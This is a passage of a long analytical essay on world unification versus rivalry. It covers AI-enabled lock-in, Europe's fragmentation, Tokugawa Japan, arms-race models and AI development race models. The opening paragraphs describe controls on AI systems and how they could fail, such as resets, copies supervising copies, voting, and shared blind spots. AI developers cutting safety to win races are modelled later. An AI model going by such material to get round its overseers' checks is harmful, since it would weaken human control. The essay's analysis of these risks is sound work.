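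Forethought's report suggests several safeguards. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, it could restart several copies of the original system, present the evidence to each in a different order, and compare their judgments. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could prevent them from hearing it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

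Stagnation would therefore make lock-in easier. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while completely stagnant. Complex life on Earth will probably die out within one or two billion years, so lasting for billions of years would require space travel, and with it significantly better technology than today's. A civilization that stopped developing too early would be unable to leave. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals than that the institution could preserve information or defeat its opponents.

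Holden Karnofsky had earlier relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He had linked to informal notes by Riedel, which *AGI and Lock-in* later expanded into a detailed argument.

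The argument is weakest where many AI systems might fail in the same way. Majority voting among copies of a system helps only if they make different mistakes, but the copies share the same blind spots, and an argument that corrupts one might corrupt them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that voting could eliminate drift that is effectively random. They also worry that hackers could cause worldwide problems in a centralized world that would not be possible in a decentralized one.

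An institution could hardly show in advance that it was safe from such failures for a million years. Even with the 1 percent yearly chance of failure in Somin's example, it would have a 37 percent chance of getting through its first century without one, so a century without failure would prove little. It could test thousands of copies of itself in simulations, but only in situations that its designers or AI systems had thought to simulate.

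People might also refuse to create an institution whose goals they could never change. Forethought's report accepts this but points out that lock-in could happen gradually. A government might first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and so on. Its hazard rate would keep falling, as in the example of a government with an 81 percent chance of never ending. The risk for premodern states instead rose and then leveled off. Whether lock-in could be permanent therefore depends on whether AI would let a government keep reducing its risk of failure, including the risk from shared flaws in the AI itself.

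### What could restart growth

Stagnation may be easier to end if nobody is trying to preserve it. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a single society with a culture that supports innovation could be enough to restart growth, so a long stagnation requires every society to fail to develop such a culture. He still thinks stagnation could last for centuries or longer, particularly if the world's cultures became more alike or a shrinking population left fewer people to do research.

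The number of independent societies could greatly affect how long worldwide stagnation lasts. Suppose each society has a 1 percent chance per century of restarting growth. A single world society then has a 90 percent chance of stagnating for a thousand years, but the chance that twenty independent societies all do so is only about 13 percent. If the twenty societies had the same schools, research rules and attitudes to new technology, the chance would be much closer to that of a single society.

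A shrinking population could make recovery less likely the longer stagnation lasted, because each generation would have fewer potential inventors. Communities with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline, since they would make up a growing share of the population. But to end the stagnation, their descendants would have to keep having large families and take up research. A community may have high birth rates partly because it rejects the way of life that supports modern science.

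## Invention and war among rival states in history

If growth restarts more easily where there are many independent societies, there should be some historical evidence of it, and Europe is the usual example. After the western Roman Empire fell, no ruler held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades, and sustained industrial growth eventually began there. Rivalry among European states also caused wars that killed millions, so Europe's history is relevant to both the benefits and the harms of a divided world.

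### Refused at home, welcome next door

David Hume argued in 1742 that the arts and sciences do best among neighboring independent states that trade and negotiate with one another. Such states compete for reputation, and the ruler of a small territory has less power to silence people. He thought the sciences had progressed slowly in China because a teacher such as Confucius had authority throughout a vast empire, where nobody dared to contradict him.

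Historians have since developed this idea into the fragmentation thesis, which attributes Europe's inventiveness to its political division. In *The European Miracle*, Eric Jones stressed that rulers had to restrain themselves because merchants and craftsmen could take their money and skills elsewhere. Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* focuses more on thinkers, who could play one ruler off against another. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* that Europe benefited because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire.

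The king of Portugal refused to fund Christopher Columbus in the 1480s, but Castile later paid for his voyage. After the Roman Inquisition forbade Galileo to publish, a printer in Leiden brought out his last major book in 1638. By contrast, when the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, Chinese sailors had no other court to ask for support. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, quote Jared Diamond's similar claim that a single despot's decision repeatedly halted innovation in China.

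Galileo's book mattered because scholars in other countries could buy it, read it and write to one another about it. Borders alone would not have helped him, since a discovery made in one state would have stayed there if every state had sealed its borders. Mokyr therefore emphasizes that a politically divided Europe had a common intellectual community. Historical examples like this are also easy to choose selectively, because projects that never found a patron have mostly left no trace.

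### Hoffman's tournament of rulers

The flight of thinkers from one state to another does not explain why Europeans came to dominate gunpowder weapons, a Chinese invention. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Philip Hoffman (2012) argues that competition alone does not explain it either, and proposes a tournament model in which rulers learn by fighting.

In a simple version of such a tournament, two rulers fight over a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory. Each must pay a fixed amount *b* to go to war, for things such as a fleet or a tax administration. Each then chooses how much military effort to make, and a ruler who makes twice as much effort as the other is twice as likely to win. If effort costs both rulers the same, each spends *P*/4 on it, so the fighting uses up half the value of the prize. War is then worth entering only if *P* is at least 4*b*. If effort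 costs one ruler three times as much as it costs the other, the disadvantaged ruler will fight only if *P* is at least 16*b*. When the prize is smaller, the stronger ruler faces no challenge and has little reason to spend money on fighting.

Rulers who fight often and spend heavily on war get better weapons through learning by doing, because they try out more guns, ships and tactics and keep what works. Improvement should therefore be fastest among evenly matched rulers who use gunpowder to fight over large prizes. European rulers did this for centuries. Chinese emperors collected less tax, worried mainly about nomads and invested in gunpowder less consistently.

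Hoffman's argument is about weapons, and it extends to other inventions only where the skills overlap. Some did, as when the ironmaster John Wilkinson made both cannon and accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. Hoffman says the consequences of Europe's lead included colonialism, the slave trade and a contribution to the Industrial Revolution. People outside Europe therefore suffered much of the harm from European rivalry.

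Mokyr's and Hoffman's explanations have different implications for whether states could keep the benefits of rivalry without the wars. If Mokyr is right that Europe was inventive because people could leave, a peaceful league of states with open borders might be just as inventive. If Hoffman is right that military spending drove the improvements, peace would have slowed them down.

### Why China united and Europe did not

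Ko, Koyama and Sng attribute the difference to the direction of outside threats. In their model, a continent is a line that enemies can attack from one end or both, and an army becomes less effective the farther it operates from its capital. A severe threat from one end favors an empire, because a small frontier state cannot raise enough money to defend itself. Threats from both ends favor several states, because an empire's capital will be far from at least one enemy.

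China's main threat came from the nomads of the northern steppe. A single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. China averaged 2.5 nomadic attacks per decade, and Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional attack per decade raised the long-run probability of unification by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. Western Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies from different directions. Ko and colleagues could not repeat their test there because data on the number of European states are available only once a century.

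If this account is right, fear of outsiders repeatedly helped reunite China after it broke apart. A world government would have no outsiders, so its provinces would have one less reason to reunite after a collapse.

### Creative people in self-governing cities

Cities allow a better test of the fragmentation thesis than continents because there are many more of them. Serafinelli and Tabellini (2017), in *Creativity over Time and Space*, collected records of 21,906 notable people in the arts, humanities, science and business who were born in Europe between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. They matched these people to the cities where they were born and died, and looked at what happened when a city became a commune, with its own participatory government and some independence from the local lord, the church or the crown.

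Becoming a commune was associated with a rise of about 26 percent in births of notable creative people, relative to the average. For a city of about 12,000 people, the sample's average size, this was 0.7 more such births per century. The number of notable people who moved in nearly doubled. General prosperity is an unlikely explanation, because these births showed no sign of rising before the change, and neither a city's size nor its wages predicted them well.

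A rising merchant class could still have caused both self-government and a demand for art and learning. To address this, Serafinelli and Tabellini used the fact that communes spread in regional waves, often when a war of succession or a conflict with the church had weakened the region's ruler. They predicted whether a city would be a commune from the share of communes among other cities in its region, which raised the estimated effect to 47 percent. This method works only if the regional waves affected a city's creativity solely through its own government. That is questionable, even with their adjustment for creativity in nearby cities, because the same upheavals could have led artists and scholars to move. The effect also loses statistical significance when the fourteenth century and earlier periods are excluded.

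More importantly, the study measures how far cities governed themselves, and a self-governing city could belong to a large kingdom. English towns ran many of their own affairs under a king with enough soldiers to deny them full independence. A world federation might keep some of the benefit by letting cities govern themselves. But communes usually appeared where higher authority was weak. They spread in northern Italy while the emperor and the pope fought each other, and they were rare or absent in the kingdom of Naples and Sicily, where the crown was strong. A world government strong enough to stop all wars would be more like the crown in Naples than the distracted emperor.

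### What the rivalry cost

The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 began as a struggle over the political and religious order of the Holy Roman Empire. It killed about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians, according to Wilson's *The Thirty Years War* (2010). The Empire lost at least a fifth of its population, a much larger proportion than in either world war. Plague and famine caused many of the deaths. According to a History Revealed article, the population took about 60 years to recover, and much of the violence was due to the large number of parties involved.

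Rivalry was expensive even in years when fewer people died. In 1750, the average European state in Ko, Koyama and Sng's comparison collected tax worth 58 grams of silver per person, compared with 11.8 grams in China. These taxes equaled 27 percent of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6 percent in China. War was the largest expense of most early modern European governments, and often took more than half their revenue, including interest on old war debts. If it took half in 1750, Europeans paid about 29 grams each for war, roughly two and a half times what the Chinese state collected for all purposes.

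Preparing for war remained expensive after the age of kings. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe report in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that German military spending rose from 1 percent of national output in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938. Many German cities were rationing butter and meat in 1935, four years before the Second World War began.

Unity did not protect China from deadly wars, however. Before 1750, China had five wars with estimated death tolls above five million, while Europe had two. Ko and colleagues warn that all such figures are highly speculative, but the pattern fits their model, in which an empire is cheaper to run than a set of rival states but more vulnerable when its defenses fail. They cite an estimate that China lost roughly 30 million people, about a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions. After the fall of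 Rome, only the Black Death caused a comparable loss across Europe as a whole.

Unification therefore gave China fewer wars between states but larger disasters when the center collapsed. How far this applies to a world government depends on who caused the disasters. Nomads played some part in the worst of them, and a world government would have no nomads beyond its borders. But An Lushan, whose rebellion almost destroyed the Tang dynasty in the eighth century, was one of the dynasty's own generals, though of nomadic origin, and a world government would also have generals who could rebel.

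### Inventive empires and fragmented regions that stayed poor

Song China (960–1279) is the most difficult case for the fragmentation thesis. Its people printed with movable type, navigated by magnetic compass, used paper money and fought with gunpowder weapons, all under one large imperial government. China was the most economically developed region in the world for much of history, not only under the Song.

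Defenders of the thesis can reply that the Song had serious rivals. The dynasty fought or paid off a series of powerful northern neighbors, and it lost northern China to one of them in 1127. Its history therefore shows that a large empire can be inventive while rivals threaten it, but not whether it would be inventive without them.

Many divided regions, however, did not industrialize. Europe had 37 states in AD 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300, centuries before the steam engine. India had many warring states after the Mughal Empire weakened in the eighteenth century, and they did not start an industrial revolution either. Hoffman's tournament model allows for this, because frequent war improves weapons only if rulers can raise large sums and choose to spend them on the new technology. But the more such conditions are needed, the less of the credit division deserves. Ko and colleagues list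 other advantages that scholars have proposed for Europe, including later marriage, better education and higher social status for inventors.

A longtermist would also ask whether rivalry made industrial growth possible or only brought it forward. If a unified Europe or an undisturbed China would have industrialized by 2300, Europe's wars brought prosperity forward by a few centuries, which on Ord's figures makes almost no difference to the long-run future. Rivalry would have been far more valuable if a unified world would never have industrialized. No historical case could settle which is true.

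### Japan after 1600

Japan allows a closer comparison, because the same country moved from rivalry to unity within a few decades. From 1467, hundreds of warlords fought one another, and none could hold much territory because their armies were temporary and their enemies had castles. In the late sixteenth century, three successive leaders built large permanent armies and effectively used new technology such as siege cannon. The last of them, Tokugawa Ieyasu, won the decisive battle in 1600. His successors governed a mostly peaceful country until 1868.

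Bressler and colleagues see unification as relief from the expense of anarchy. In their formal model, rival states pay for wars and for weapons to deter attack, and conquest by one side can end both expenses. They call the period after 1600 peaceful and prosperous. But they acknowledge leaving out the benefits of political competition and the danger that a bad regime will entrench itself, which are the main considerations a critic of unification would raise.

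Unification also led to deaths abroad. After Toyotomi Hideyoshi united Japan in 1590, he had perhaps the most powerful army in the world and no enemies left at home. He had won over many warlords by promising them the rewards of future conquests. In 1592 he invaded Korea, starting a six-year war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions.

Other writers associate Tokugawa rule with technological standstill. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan went back to the sword after its armies had used firearms in great numbers. The government restricted gunmaking, and gun design changed little for two centuries. In the 1630s the government also barred Japanese people from traveling abroad and confined trade with Europeans to the Dutch. When American steam warships arrived in 1853, Japan had nothing to match them. But Perrin thought the story hopeful,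 because a society had given up a dangerous weapon.

A lack of progress in guns is poor evidence of general stagnation, because a country at peace has little use for better ones. Civilian inventions are more informative, and Tokugawa Japan had some impressive ones. Osaka merchants were trading rice futures by 1730, and in 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a patient under general anesthesia, about four decades before Western surgeons did. The population grew strongly in the seventeenth century but leveled off in the eighteenth. Japan seems to have been developing slowly, with no sign of an industrial revolution of its own.

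It is also hard to tell whether unity or isolation slowed Japan. The travel ban came a generation after unification, so a slowdown starting in 1600 would point to unity, and one starting in the 1640s would point to isolation. In 1720 the government relaxed its ban on Western books, and Japanese study of European medicine and astronomy later flourished, which suggests that isolation did much of the harm. Japan still had more than two hundred domains, whose lords could not fight one another but kept their own budgets and policies. Counts of new techniques and notable inventors by domain and decade, similar to the data that Serafinelli and Tabellini assembled for Europe, would help separate these explanations. If the freest domains produced the most inventions, Japan would be better evidence for a loose federation than for or against unity.

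Even on the most pessimistic reading, Japan's stagnation lasted about 250 years and ended soon after foreigners arrived with better technology. A stagnant world state would face no foreign warships, but it would also lack outside sources of knowledge such as the Dutch books that reached Japan.

### From muskets to weapons that could kill everyone

When Galileo's book came out in Leiden, the Thirty Years' War had lasted twenty years and the Dutch were also at war with Spain. Armies were ruining large parts of Germany, but a Dutch printer could still set type, sell books and receive letters from abroad. Europe gained from having many states because some of them were always in good enough condition to carry on such work.

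A large nuclear war could remove that protection, since smoke in the atmosphere could ruin harvests in countries that took no part. It would also end the learning by doing in Hoffman's tournament. A king who lost a battle because his muskets fired too slowly could buy better ones and fight again, but a government that had lost its cities could not. Bressler and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons may make attacking so damaging to the attacker that no state would choose it. They add that their model does not cover accidental nuclear war or the damage to other countries.

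European kings whose armies fought with muskets never risked destroying every state on the continent, so their success is little guide to whether that risk would be worth taking. If every major war in Europe's past had carried a 1 percent chance of destroying all its states, the chance of surviving fifty such wars would have been about 61 percent. Any surviving historians could still have described how rivalry had made Europe rich.

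## Arms races and the erosion of safety

The rulers in Hoffman's tournament fought over prizes such as territory and glory. States that want no such prize can still end up in an arms race, because each has to guess what the other intends. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. The steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbors feel less safe, so they take similar steps.

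### Two peaceful neighbors

Suppose two countries share a border. Each has 100 tanks, and neither wants the other's land. The eastern country's generals decide that 100 tanks could not stop a surprise attack, so they buy 50 more. The western government can count the new tanks but cannot tell whether they are meant for defense or attack. If it trusts its neighbor and is wrong, it could lose its independence, and there is no higher authority to rescue it, so it buys 80 more. Ten years later each country has 400 tanks, and neither is any safer than it was with 100. Promises of peace would do little to prevent this, since a government planning an attack would make the same promises.

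The security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. A world authority able to punish any attacker would remove the need to arm for self-defense, which is a large part of the case for unification. But some states arm because they intend to attack, as Germany did in the 1930s, and their neighbors are right to arm in response. It can be very hard to tell at the time which kind of race is under way.

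### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, described arms races with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

*x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the speeds at which they change. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much each state is held back by the burden of its own. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbor, and are negative if goodwill outweighs grievance.

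Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*), with a matching formula for *y*. When the grievances are positive, the two states settle at these levels only if *ab* > *kl*, meaning restraint outweighs fear.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2 a year, and *g* and *h* are both 10. If the states ignored each other's arms, each would settle at 50. If *k* and *l* are both 0.1, *ab* (0.04) exceeds *kl* (0.01), so the race is stable, and mutual fear doubles each state's arms to 100. If *k* and *l* are both 0.3, *kl* rises to 0.09, which exceeds *ab*, so the race is unstable. Starting from zero, each state has 172 units of arms after ten years, 639 after twenty and 1,909 after thirty.

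An unstable pair can also disarm. Suppose *k* and *l* stay at 0.3 but goodwill replaces the grievances, so that *g* and *h* are −10. If both states start with more than 100 units, they still arm without limit. If both start with fewer than 100, they disarm completely. Two pairs of countries with identical fears could therefore have opposite outcomes because one pair began with slightly fewer weapons.

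Richardson found that the military budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War fit his equations closely, but he had only four data points. The equations also leave out negotiation and foresight. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, largely because leaders changed their policies. Equations with constants estimated in 1985 would not have predicted this decline.

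### Racing to the precipice

The states in Richardson's model compete to have more weapons. In a race to be first with a new technology, a competitor can also get ahead by skipping safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to develop artificial intelligence, but the model can apply to any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first.

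In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

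A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which has a 1 in *n* chance of happening. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in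 disaster.

A larger *μ* makes skill more important compared with shortcuts. With *μ* at 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. More surprisingly, information about capabilities can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. If the enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

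When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Other models cover how teams divide their resources. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

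In this model, a single developer would take every precaution because it would have nobody to beat. This seems to favor a unified world order only because the model includes no reason to skimp on safety except speed. A developer without rivals can also skimp to save money or because its officials are overconfident. The Soviet state had no competitors in its electricity industry, yet a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

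### Luck, laggards and false confidence

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added a measure of how much a lead matters, called decisiveness, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). If one of two states is ahead by 0.1, it has a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, a 73 percent chance when it is 10, and a 99 percent chance when it is 50. States are more tempted to cut corners on safety when a small lead almost guarantees victory, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

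Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information in highly decisive races and safer in all others.

During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, but in 1961 it discovered that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A mistaken belief may have started the build-up, but it cannot explain why most of it came after the United States knew it was ahead.

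The atomic bomb is a similar case. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller urged the US government to delay to allow more calculations. Fear of a German bomb was one reason for pressing on. Germany's surrender ended that race more than two months before the first test in July 1945, though the war with Japan continued.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race in which states can use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. It focuses on states that have fallen behind. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits, but a capable and very hostile state that is slightly behind cuts corners because doing so gives it a real chance of winning. If that state catches up, it becomes more careful and the shared risk falls. Helping a rival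 catch up could therefore make a bitter race safer, but few governments would take that chance.

In the same model, safety research can backfire. Suppose a state could deploy a powerful weapon with a 40 percent chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5 percent chance, and chooses the weaker one. Engineers then reduce the powerful weapon's chance of disaster to 20 percent. If the state switches to the powerful weapon as a result, the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 20 percent. This risk compensation occurs only when states were previously avoiding the most dangerous version. If they were going to use it anyway, making it safer lowers the chance of disaster.

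### Restraint without a ruler

If the danger is great enough, rivals may hold back even when no authority forces them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, the stable outcome is pacing, in which firms slow down to let safety research keep up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

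Firms can tolerate a level of danger that anyone else would consider very high. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent if they paced. Racing together is then more profitable than pacing together as long as the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year. If the annual risk were just under 5 percent, the risk over a decade would be about 40 percent. The firms accept this because, in the model, a disaster costs them only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

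Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, but teams in their older model choose their safety level once, so learning about a rival can only tempt or frighten them into cutting safety. Openness is more useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms keep adjusting their speed, so each can speed up when it sees a rival break away.

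Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states directly. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. Racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Near-equal states race if they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. If catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. At some intermediate levels of severity, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. At other intermediate levels, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing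 superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the idea that a terrible enough shared disaster will deter states. If a state thinks coming second would be infinitely bad, it will drop its precautions to gain speed. That is true, but the conclusion depends on the state seeing the loss as infinite. The Soviet Union lost the race for the atomic bomb and survived four years in which only the United States had one. A government that remembers this should fear extinction more than second place, although it might not in the middle of a crisis.

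Some evidence of how people behave in such races comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference.

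In exploratory analyses, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. Falling behind seemed to encourage it too, though this effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be as reckless if a disaster would harm both sides.

The AI developer Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised this policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". This resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive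 called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and leaders of rival firms voiced support. Firms differ from states, however, because a firm that loses a race may go bankrupt but will not be invaded, and a government can impose the same safety rule on every firm in its territory.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Early studies found that arms races often lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between major powers. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a single war could count many times. Later findings, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize, are more mixed. One study found that short bursts of rapid arming do not raise the risk of war. Another found that most kinds of arms race make conflict more likely, but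 not those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals.

Even a strong correlation would not show that arms races cause wars. Governments that expect a war buy weapons, so the expectation may explain both the race and the war. Studies that start from disputes have another problem, because they leave out every arms race that prevented a dispute.

Suppose 100 pairs of states are in arms races and 100 are not. Mutual fear limits the racing pairs to 20 disputes, 10 of which lead to war. The other pairs have 60 disputes, 15 of which lead to war. Overall, 10 percent of the racing pairs go to war, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the arms races made war less likely. But a researcher who looks only at disputes finds that half of them end in war after an arms race and only a quarter without one, so arms races appear to make war twice as likely.

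To avoid this error, researchers would have to follow all pairs of rivals, including those that never had a dispute, and compare pairs that were equally hostile before they began to arm. Hostility is hard to measure without counting weapons, so even this comparison would leave doubt.

### False alarms and secret laboratories

Rivalry can also cause a catastrophe that neither side intends. In November 1979, computers at the US air defense command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

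A false warning of attack is dangerous only if somebody is ready to act on it within minutes. Both superpowers kept missiles on high alert because each feared that the other might destroy them on the ground. Both sides gave up time to check warnings for a better chance of striking back, much as a team in the race models gives up safety for speed. The alarms did not lead to war, because people checked other evidence and doubted the machines. Optimists can take this as proof that the safeguards worked, although in Petrov's case the safeguard was partly one man's judgment.

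The Soviet biological weapons program shows how hard it is to end a race by agreement. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its program in secret, much of it behind an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992.

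The convention had no system of inspections, and Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were cheating too, although the American program had already closed. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said fear of the Americans catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety.

A world authority with inspectors in every country might have caught the violation sooner, although a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons. The authority would also have to be trustworthy. The Soviet government had complete access to its own laboratories and used its power to hide them, and no foreign intelligence services would be watching a world government that ran a similar program.

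### Great-power war as a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord counts great-power war as an existential risk factor because governments at war, or expecting one, find it harder to cooperate against pandemics and may build and use weapons that they would otherwise leave alone. He measures a factor's contribution by asking how much total risk would fall if the factor were as low as possible:

contribution = Pr(*X* | factor at its current level) − Pr(*X* | factor at its minimum)

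Ord guesses that about a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war in that time. He puts total risk for the century at one in six, so by his estimates great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than the 0.1 percentage points (one in a thousand) he gives for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe.

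Ord offers this as a rough personal estimate. It can't simply be added to the shares for other risks, because they overlap. If a war led a government to release an engineered virus, the catastrophe would count toward both war and engineered pandemics. In *Great power conflict*, 80,000 Hours considers only existential catastrophes directly due to war and puts the chance of one in the next century between 0.05 and 2 percent, a fortyfold range.

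By Ord's figures, abolishing great-power war would reduce the total risk from about 16.7 percent to 15 percent. Unification might reduce the risk more, because it would also end peacetime races between states, or less, if factions fought a civil war for control of the world government. Either way, most of the risk Ord sees would remain, including much of the danger from new technologies that a peaceful world could still misuse.

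Ord became more worried about nuclear war after writing *The Precipice*. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he argues that Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the danger, and he expects nuclear stockpiles to start growing again after decades of decline. He had not rated the existential risk higher in *The Precipice* partly because there was no known scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to human extinction. That would be less reassuring if arsenals became much larger.

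### Defenses and deterrence

Rivalry also leads governments to fund protective technology. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding Moderna's work on mRNA vaccines in 2013, partly to defend soldiers against unfamiliar diseases and biological attack. Seven years later, Moderna was among the first companies to produce a Covid-19 vaccine. In a peaceful world, civilian agencies might have funded the same research, but it is easy to postpone work on vaccines against diseases that do not yet exist when nobody fears an attack. Other defenses help only one side. A missile shield, for example, protects one country's citizens but gives its rivals a reason to build more missiles.

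Defenders of a divided world also point out that deterrence has held since 1945. No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war, and the great powers have avoided anything resembling the world wars, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. Each side is deterred because it knows the other could retaliate. That would no longer be true if one side could carry out what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike", destroying its enemy without suffering retaliation.

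Eighty-one years without such a war is encouraging, but it rules out only fairly high annual risks. If the risk had been 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been less than 2 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been 44 percent, and at 0.1 percent, 92 percent. The record therefore fits both of the lower rates reasonably well, but over the next hundred years the chance of war would be about 10 percent at 0.1 percent a year and 63 percent at 1 percent a year.

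## What long competition selects for

Even if deterrence prevented every future war between great powers, the states, firms and cultures of a divided world would still compete for land, customers and followers. The best competitors grow, or others copy them, whether or not anyone values what they do. This makes little difference over a decade, but over thousands of years it could change what people are like and what they want.

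### Futures nobody chose

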